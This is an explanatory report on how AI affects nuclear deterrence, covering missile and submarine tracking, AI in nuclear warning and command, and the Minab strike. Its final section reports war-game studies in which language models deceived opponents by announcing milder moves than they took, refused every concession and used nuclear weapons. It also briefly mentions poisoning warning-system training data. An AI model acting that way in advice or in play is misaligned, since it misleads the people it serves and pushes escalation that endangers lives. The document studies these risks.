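Suppose the truck drives at 40 km/h and one warhead destroys any truck within 3 km. If a satellite photographed the truck an hour before the attacker fired, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 60 km of where it was photographed. Covering that circle would take about 400 warheads. An attacker that could follow the truck continuously until firing would need about 44, or about five if its missiles also came from a nearby submarine and arrived in ten minutes. The real numbers would be lower, because a truck has to stay on roads or firm ground. Shortening the gaps between sightings matters as much as recognising the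 truck.

Defenders make use of those gaps. Joel Wit, a former US diplomat who has often met North Korean officials, told The World (2019) that the North Koreans know when American spy satellites pass overhead and can time their activities around them. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, many North Korean missile bases lie in narrow mountain valleys and have underground shelters for the trucks.

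Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, but continuous coverage requires many of them. Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, estimated in his MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, that tracking missile trucks from space would require at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The price has probably fallen since then. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that SpaceX alone has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s.

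MacDonald's other conclusion, that cheap countermeasures would defeat such a system, has probably held up better. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or move its trucks in short bursts at night. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* argues that other researchers have greatly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assume that armies will operate their trucks badly. Both of his studies rely on models rather than tests against a real army.

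The evidence from real wars is mixed. During the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots saw 42 launches of Iraqi Scud missiles but located the launcher well enough to attack it only eight times. The air force's own survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, because some of the targets may have been decoys or ordinary trucks. In June 2025, Israel's military said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in 12 days. Drones and better intelligence have evidently made launchers easier to find. But Israel controlled much of the airspace, and Iran was still firing when the war ended. Israel also had days to search, while an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have minutes or hours.

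Combining different kinds of data could shorten the search. Missile trucks need guards and usually separate crews for the warheads, and these people drive other vehicles and talk to each other. Drones, phones and hacked security cameras can reveal where the trucks are, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). Some of the 32 experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that phone and other commercial data could reveal the daily routines of people who work with nuclear weapons. Police combine data on citizens in much the same way. Even if an army confiscates its soldiers' phones, moving a missile and its escort will leave other traces.

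### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Passive sonar listens for the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the submarine can usually hear these pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that a British one and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

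The size of the ocean is a separate problem. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 km/h and detects any submarine within 5 km. It searches 200 square kilometres an hour, so it would need 17 years to cover 30 million square kilometres, roughly the area in which American missile submarines might be. A hundred such vehicles would need two months. Even then they might miss a submarine that had moved into an area they had already searched. If its movements are random,

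chance of detection = 1 − e^(−area searched / total area)

One complete sweep gives a 63% chance of detecting the submarine, and three sweeps, which take about six months, raise it to 95%. The hunters would also have to follow every submarine they found until the attack. Today's underwater drones would do worse because they are slower and have limited endurance.

False alarms make the search harder, because submarines are even rarer in the ocean than wanted people are in a city. Stefanick writes that sonar software may have to decide thousands or even millions of times an hour whether a sound comes from a submarine. If 100 vehicles each made a million such decisions an hour, and wrongly reported a submarine once in a million, they would raise 2,400 false alarms a day in an ocean that might contain ten submarines. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the quiet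 submarines.

AI can help find submarines by combining weak clues. Finabel (2026), a European military research body, describes how analysts already simulate many possible paths for a submarine and update the probability of each as new signals arrive. More computing power lets them consider more paths and more sensors. But analysts cannot reliably tell from passive sonar whether a submarine carries nuclear missiles, so they may find one that has none.

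Other sensors add little so far. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but only over a short distance. Satellite radar can sometimes detect surface disturbances made by a submarine, but Stefanick found no evidence that this works reliably against a missile submarine moving slowly at great depth. Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced sonar in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Meanwhile, submarines are getting quieter and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Warming also changes how sound travels through water, and simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that it will shorten detection ranges in most of the North Atlantic and western Pacific areas studied.

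Navies keep their detection rates secret, so outsiders can't check these conclusions against actual patrols. The known cases mostly involve noisy submarines in confined waters. In 2018, for example, Japan's navy easily detected a Chinese attack submarine near the disputed Senkaku Islands, according to RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare*. That case is weak evidence about whether anyone could find a much quieter American missile submarine in the middle of the Pacific.

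### China's sensor network and the 95% claim

Geography puts some countries' submarines at greater risk than others. Chinese and Russian missile submarines mostly stay in seas near home, where their own ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. In a sea of one million square kilometres, the 100 vehicles in the example above would have a 95% chance of detecting a submarine in only about six days. But the vehicles would have to survive there, and the defender could put its own sensors on the seabed to find them.

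China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space, according to Graham and Singer in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US Navy's submarine forces, told a congressional commission in March 2026 that China was trying to narrow America's "stealth margin", Asia Times reported. Among the other witnesses, however, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) described the network as more of an ambition than a working capability, and Erickson (2026) judged in *Statement for the Record* that the United States still had substantial superiority under the sea.

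In August 2025, researchers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described AI that combines data from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with water temperature and salinity measurements. In computer simulations, it located submarines about 95% of the time, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). If a navy had the same chance of finding each of eight missile submarines at sea, and the chances were independent, it would find all eight 66% of the time.

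But nobody has reported such a result at sea. RUSI points out that the simulation assumed many layers of linked sensors, and presumably good data on the sounds of the target submarines. Such a system would work mainly in narrow passages or waters that China controlled, and American missile submarines can avoid both. The sensors are a greater threat to American attack submarines, which might enter those waters to hunt Chinese missile submarines. The network could therefore make China's ability to retaliate more secure, which would give it less reason to fire early.

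Some researchers expect much larger changes. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, argue that so many kinds of sensor are improving that hiding a submarine may become impossible, probably by the 2050s. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, says AI is already making the ocean transparent. The disagreement is partly about dates. Stefanick expects missile submarines to survive for "the next 20 years and beyond", but those 20 years end in the mid-2040s. For the present, Sanchez has the better case, because he examined what each technology can detect and found only one modest improvement.

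### Software that hides as well as finds

The same software can also help a defender hide. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may improve deception at least as much as detection. A defender could use it to plan decoys' movements and imitate the radio traffic of a real missile unit. If 100 launchers travelled among 400 convincing decoys, an attacker would have to destroy 500 targets. Submarines can also use decoys, such as underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of their noise.

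Relying on deception is risky because it deters only an enemy who knows he may be wrong. An attacker who mistook the decoys for the whole force might feel safe enough to strike. No one has published a realistic test of AI that hides weapons against AI that finds them, so Geist's argument and the case for AI detection are both largely untested.

In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider both sides and expect countries to remain able to retaliate, mainly because an attacker must overcome every kind of weapon at once, while a defender can respond with measures as simple as netting. Lalwani also doubted, on 80,000 Hours, that a president would simply trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons.

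Their argument is weaker if technology improves faster than defenders can react. That has happened before, though less completely than an attacker would need. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could threaten deterrence again. A sudden breakthrough is most plausible if sensors already record a signal that people have missed. Otherwise, the attacker must build and deploy new sensors, which takes years and gives the other side time to respond.

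### What governments do when they feel exposed

AI can increase the risk of war even if it can't find hidden missiles and submarines. Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND report based on workshops with experts, that what an opponent believes AI can do may matter as much as what it can actually do. These beliefs are hard to correct. Satellites can count missile silos, but no government can inspect a rival's secret tracking software, and the rival has good reasons not to reveal how well it works. A cautious general may therefore assume that it works well.

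One response is to build more weapons. If an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 95% to 99%, the defender needs 500 launchers instead of 100 to keep an average of five survivors. The attacker may then want more warheads to target them, even if neither side plans to start a war.

A government can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it leaves leaders only minutes to discover that a warning is false. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a retired Chinese missile officer who wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons arrived. The US government suspects that China is adopting such a policy.

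In a crisis, a government might instead send its missile trucks and submarines out of their bases. This would make them harder to destroy, but the other side could take the movement for preparations to attack. Many countries store warheads apart from missiles to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch, and would have to bring the two together first. The extra convoys and radio messages would also give an enemy's software more to detect.

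Governments are expanding their nuclear forces. China had about 350 nuclear warheads in 2021 and about 600 by the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and it has built hundreds of missile silos. RUSI suggests two possible motives, neither of which requires AI. China may want to protect itself against an American first strike or to use nuclear threats more actively.

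Most of the evidence linking AI to these changes is people saying they are worried about it. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 Tsinghua University report that described growing concern in China and Russia about technology for tracking missile trucks. They also describe a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that the United States should build its own missile trucks because AI and better sensors threatened its submarines. That is the clearest example of someone proposing new nuclear weapons because of AI, but it is only a proposal. Su and colleagues write that AI has "not yet been directly associated" with the early-warning systems that countries are building to support launch on warning.

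The influence of missile defence on nuclear weapons programmes is much clearer. When Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons in 2018, including a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, he presented them as Russia's answer to American missile defences. Pakistan developed a missile with several warheads partly to overcome India's defences. Some of those defences now use AI, which makes AI's separate influence even harder to measure.

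## How AI enters nuclear warning and command

A government that plans to launch on warning needs accurate warnings. Computers have helped produce these warnings since the Cold War, mostly with simple software. No government has said that it lets AI decide whether to start a nuclear war. The more immediate danger is that the people who make that decision will believe a false warning from a computer when they have only minutes to check it.

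### From sensor to launch order

Leaders receive warning of an attack and give their orders through a network called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The American one consists of more than 200 separate programmes. Its mission is "always/never", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of 30 specialists. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and never otherwise. If Russia launched missiles at the United States, the network would work roughly like this:

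1. Satellites detect the heat of the rockets' exhaust within about a minute. Ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. Officers compare the reports and judge whether the attack is real.
3. The president confers with military commanders and other advisers.
4. The president chooses one of the war plans that the military has prepared, or decides to wait. No one else has to agree.
5. The military sends out a coded order, and the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers check that it is genuine before they fire.

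A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. The president might therefore have ten minutes or less for the third and fourth steps.

Missile-warning systems already use AI in the form of rule-based software, which recognises a launch and works out where the missile is going before human operators check the result (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). Rule-based software follows conditions that people have written, so the same input always gives the same output. Machine-learning systems instead find their own patterns in data, and even their developers often can't explain a particular answer. A newer program, Pathfinder, merges data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks.

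| Stage | AI in the United States |
|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles | In use, mostly rule-based |
| Merging data from many sensors | In use |
| Maintaining weapons and equipment | In use or under development; specialists see little risk |
| Protecting networks from hackers | Under development |
| Drafting war plans and advising leaders | Strategic Command wants AI to speed up human decisions, but has published few details |
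| Deciding to launch | Ruled out by stated policy |

The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that much of the American network was too old to run modern AI. Nobody outside the government knows whether language models have any role in it. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although the department is still using AI to improve NC3 cybersecurity.

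Other countries disclose less. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research suggesting that Chinese leaders would send a nuclear order straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. China is adding radars and warning satellites, and its air force's early-warning academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the paths of hypersonic missiles. In India, a council chaired by the prime minister has sole authority to order a launch, and Indian diplomats have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Putin unveiled in 2018 and that would reportedly steer itself after launch.

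### False alarms before AI

Warning systems have gone wrong several times without AI. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training simulation had got into the live computers. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip made American displays show missiles that did not exist. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

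The best-known false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating.

The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Radar would have detected real missiles some minutes later, and it detected none. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

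Petrov's job was to report what the satellites detected. He had no missiles to fire, although popular accounts often say that he refused to fire. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do, and they might have waited for radar data. He removed a risk of nuclear war, but nobody can say how large it was.

### How a trained warning system could fail

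A machine-learning system trained on thousands of examples of sunlit clouds might have avoided Petrov's false alarm, but the satellites were new and nobody had yet collected those examples. Machine-learning systems often do badly when conditions differ from their training data, and warning systems have to interpret unusual events.

Training an AI system to recognise a nuclear attack is especially hard because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Developers can use data from test launches, space rockets and simulations. But a real attacker might behave differently, and the system could learn quirks of the simulation instead of signs of an attack.

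Attacks are also so rare that most alarms will be false, even from an excellent system. Suppose software checks the sky once a minute, detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It will raise about one false alarm every two years. If the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, only about 0.2% of the alarms will be real.

The same alarm is more likely to be true in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that day, an alarm will be true about 87% of the time. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, it will be true about 6% of the time. Whether to believe the alarm therefore depends mostly on a political judgement about the enemy's intentions, which better sensors can't settle. Petrov made this kind of judgement when he asked himself why anyone would attack with five missiles.

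A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose ground radar confirms 99% of real attacks but only one in 1,000 false alarms. On the ordinary-year figures above, about 65% of alarms raised by both systems would be real, up from 0.2%. Using a single AI model to merge the satellite and radar data could weaken this protection, because one flaw in the model might distort how both are read.

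An enemy might also cause errors on purpose. Changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can fool a machine-learning system, and someone who tampers with its training data can plant mistakes that appear much later. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that attackers could also steal sensitive data from a model or shut it down at a crucial moment. A hidden attacker could try to make one nuclear power believe that another had fired. Keeping the system off the internet makes these attacks harder, but an attacker could still tamper with the software or its updates before they are installed.

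### What AI could improve

The best argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that it could give leaders more time. If they had ten minutes to decide, software that recognised an attack two minutes sooner would give them twelve. It could also detect threats that people might miss, such as low-flying cruise missiles, or notice that a supposed attack resembled a training exercise. Detecting more attacks would help even a country that never meant to fire first, because its bombers could take off and its leaders could reach shelter.

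But a government might not use the extra minutes to think. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and leave leaders with less time than before. A panellist at the organisation's February 2026 roundtable pointed out that delay can itself calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Governments can also gain time without AI, most obviously by protecting their weapons well enough to survive an attack, so that they don't need to fire before a warhead lands.

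AI is safest where people have time to check its output. Software that predicts when a radar will need a new part, for example, may be wrong without hurting anyone. The roundtable sorted nuclear uses into eight groups, from weapons research to sending orders, and participants worried most about AI that advises decision-makers.

### Whether people would overrule the machine

Petrov disbelieved his computer, but psychologists have found that people often trust a computer even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with 80 students who monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid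 gave an instruction that the other instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test on a military task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how thoroughly they believed the system had been tested.

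Neither experiment used missile-warning officers, who train for years and know the consequences of a mistake. But training doesn't always prevent mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

A warning officer might also trust a machine too little. If the software raises a false alarm every month, officers will learn to ignore it and may ignore its warning of a real attack. Good training has to teach them when the system tends to be wrong, which is hard when the event it is built to detect has never happened.

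### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to taking people out of the decision. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from interviews with people who worked on it:

1. The leaders switched it on in a crisis.
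2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the military command.
3. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers could fire special rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

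Perimeter was only partly automatic. According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered a version without the officers and rejected it. The system may have made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service, but how it works now is secret.

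Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) that the United States needs its own dead hand system because faster weapons leave a president too little time to respond. Such a system would make retaliation more certain if Washington were destroyed. But if it acted on warning alone, rather than waiting for nuclear explosions, a false alarm could start a war.

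A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent, since a leader who has handed over the launch decision can't back out. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz studied this in *Out of the Loop* (2025), with experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia invaded Estonia and made nuclear threats. Threats that relied on an automated launch system could be more believable, and make people more willing to back down, than threats that left the decision to humans.

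Participants in the experiment learned about the automated system by reading a description of it. A real government would have to prove to its enemy that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, which is very difficult with secret software. Still, the result is worrying because it gives reckless leaders a reason to want automation, even if automation makes an accidental war more likely.

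### The school in Minab

The most disputed recent example of people acting on AI-supported advice involved conventional weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a figure of more than 170, mostly students.

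In the Iran war, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. The software, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon, grew out of a 2017 project to bring AI to the armed forces (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). It combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps to choose weapons. With its help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

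Most press accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school stood beside buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that was once part of the same base. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected.

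Accounts differ more about the AI's role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, which reportedly ran inside Maven, had apparently not played a decisive part. An unpublished Pentagon review reportedly names three contributing causes: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) therefore overstates the findings it describes.

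These accounts can all be true. If a database lists a school as a naval building, software that works perfectly will recommend it as a target, and a careful officer working without the software might too. Nobody has yet established whether people would have caught the error if they had relied less on Maven.

The companies have said little to settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

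The Pentagon could answer many of these questions but has not published its inquiry. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. Four months later, the administration had not directly accepted blame. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that officials meant to withhold the findings until after the November elections. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

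Speed alone doesn't explain what happened. A half-hour check of each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, which 63 people could have done in one eight-hour shift. The military probably also chose many of those targets well before the war began. But checking helps only if the checker can see the right information, and here the most important note was in a system that apparently didn't feed into the target list.

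### What governments have promised

Britain, France and the United States told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle at a meeting in Peru. By mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly made such a promise, according to SIPRI, but Russia had not.

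The promises are also weaker than they sound. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 returned to vaguer wording, calling for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without mentioning nuclear ones. In the United States, the 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a launch decision. Strategic Command repeated that promise in March 2025, and Saalman notes that nobody has explicitly withdrawn it, but the Trump administration issued no nuclear policy review in 2025.

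American law doesn't go as far as the policy. The defence act for 2025 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. This is a statement of policy and doesn't ban particular uses. In 2023, members of Congress proposed banning the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but the proposal didn't become law.

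Non-binding UN resolutions have drawn less support when they address AI in nuclear command than when they address military AI in general. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a broad resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. In November 2025 one of its committees approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions and both the United States and Russia against.

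### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Governments broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but not on what control means (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). A president with ten minutes, one recommendation and no other source of information is "in the loop", but so is one who can question the officers, look at the raw radar data and wait. For this reason, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* calls for governments to go beyond the phrase "in the loop" and agree on how far AI may enter nuclear systems, and in what form.

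A more useful promise would cover the steps before the decision. Governments could require two warning systems that share neither sensors nor software, and ensure officers can see the data behind an alarm. They could also test officers regularly with convincing false alarms and measure how often the officers catch them. Other countries would find these measures hard to verify, since software is easy to hide and change, but a government would have good reason to adopt them anyway.

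AI used in conventional war could raise the risk of nuclear war even if humans kept perfect control over launch orders. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire nuclear or conventional missiles, and American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack. SIPRI warns that a strike or cyberattack on such equipment could look like the start of an attack on a country's nuclear forces, even if the attacker didn't intend one. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous conventional weapons require "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in the loop. If an outdated database listed a nuclear-armed launcher as conventional, software could select it as a target, and an officer might approve the strike without knowing that the launcher had nuclear weapons.

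## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A president who alone can order a nuclear launch may still read an assessment that a language model wrote, or choose from options it helped draft. Military planners usually give leaders several options to compare, so a model that left out a ceasefire could influence a war even if a person made the decision. When researchers had models play or advise leaders in simulated crises, the models often threatened to use nuclear weapons. How often they went beyond threats depended so heavily on the rules and wording of the test that the published rates can't be used to predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

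Bad advice matters more when leaders are in a hurry. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and giving them more information than they can absorb. Automation bias could also stop leaders from questioning AI's advice.

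### The first experiments

Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five language models in charge of invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight countries went through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. The 2025 paper found that simple changes to how users set up such a game substantially reduced escalation.

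*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also made much the same choices whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran the experiment that has drawn the most attention. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, which he based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn:

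1. Each model assessed the crisis and how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it meant to do (the signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (the action).
4. The program revealed both actions at once and generally gave territory to the side that had acted more forcefully.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A side with a large enough lead in territory won the game outright.

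Payne could measure deception because he separated each model's signal from its action. When Claude chose an action low on the scale, it matched what it had announced 84% of the time, but when it chose a more forceful one, it had usually announced something milder. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception.

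The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

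GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight. In one contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a tactical strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suggests that safety training had given the model a high threshold for escalation, not an absolute limit.

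But the games with deadlines also had more alarming storylines. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one of which included proposing a ceasefire. The closest they came was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the models had little reason to concede under his rules. A side that acted less forcefully than its opponent lost territory, and in several scenarios the models were told that backing down would bring disaster.

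Gemini chose one of the three all-out nuclear attacks that occurred. The other two came from a rule meant to imitate accidents in war, which gave every nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming up to three steps more forceful. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, but the program turned both into attacks on cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, counts 46 such accidents and notes that none could make an action milder. Real accidents can escalate a war, so the rule has a purpose, but its results shouldn't count as the model's choices.

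### What the 95% refers to

News reports used the study's 95% figure for two different results. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives it as the share of games with nuclear threats, while *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) gives it as the share in which the weapons were used. Both have a basis in the paper, which reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21.

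The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because Payne counted every action that he ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to destroy cities. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike.

The figure also applies to whole games rather than individual decisions. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or a more severe action in at most 11% of its decisions.

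### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to raise the pressure. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

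The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The combined share of answers for the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

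The advice was often inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Two officials who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

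The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made less difference. It raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no clear effect on the other five.

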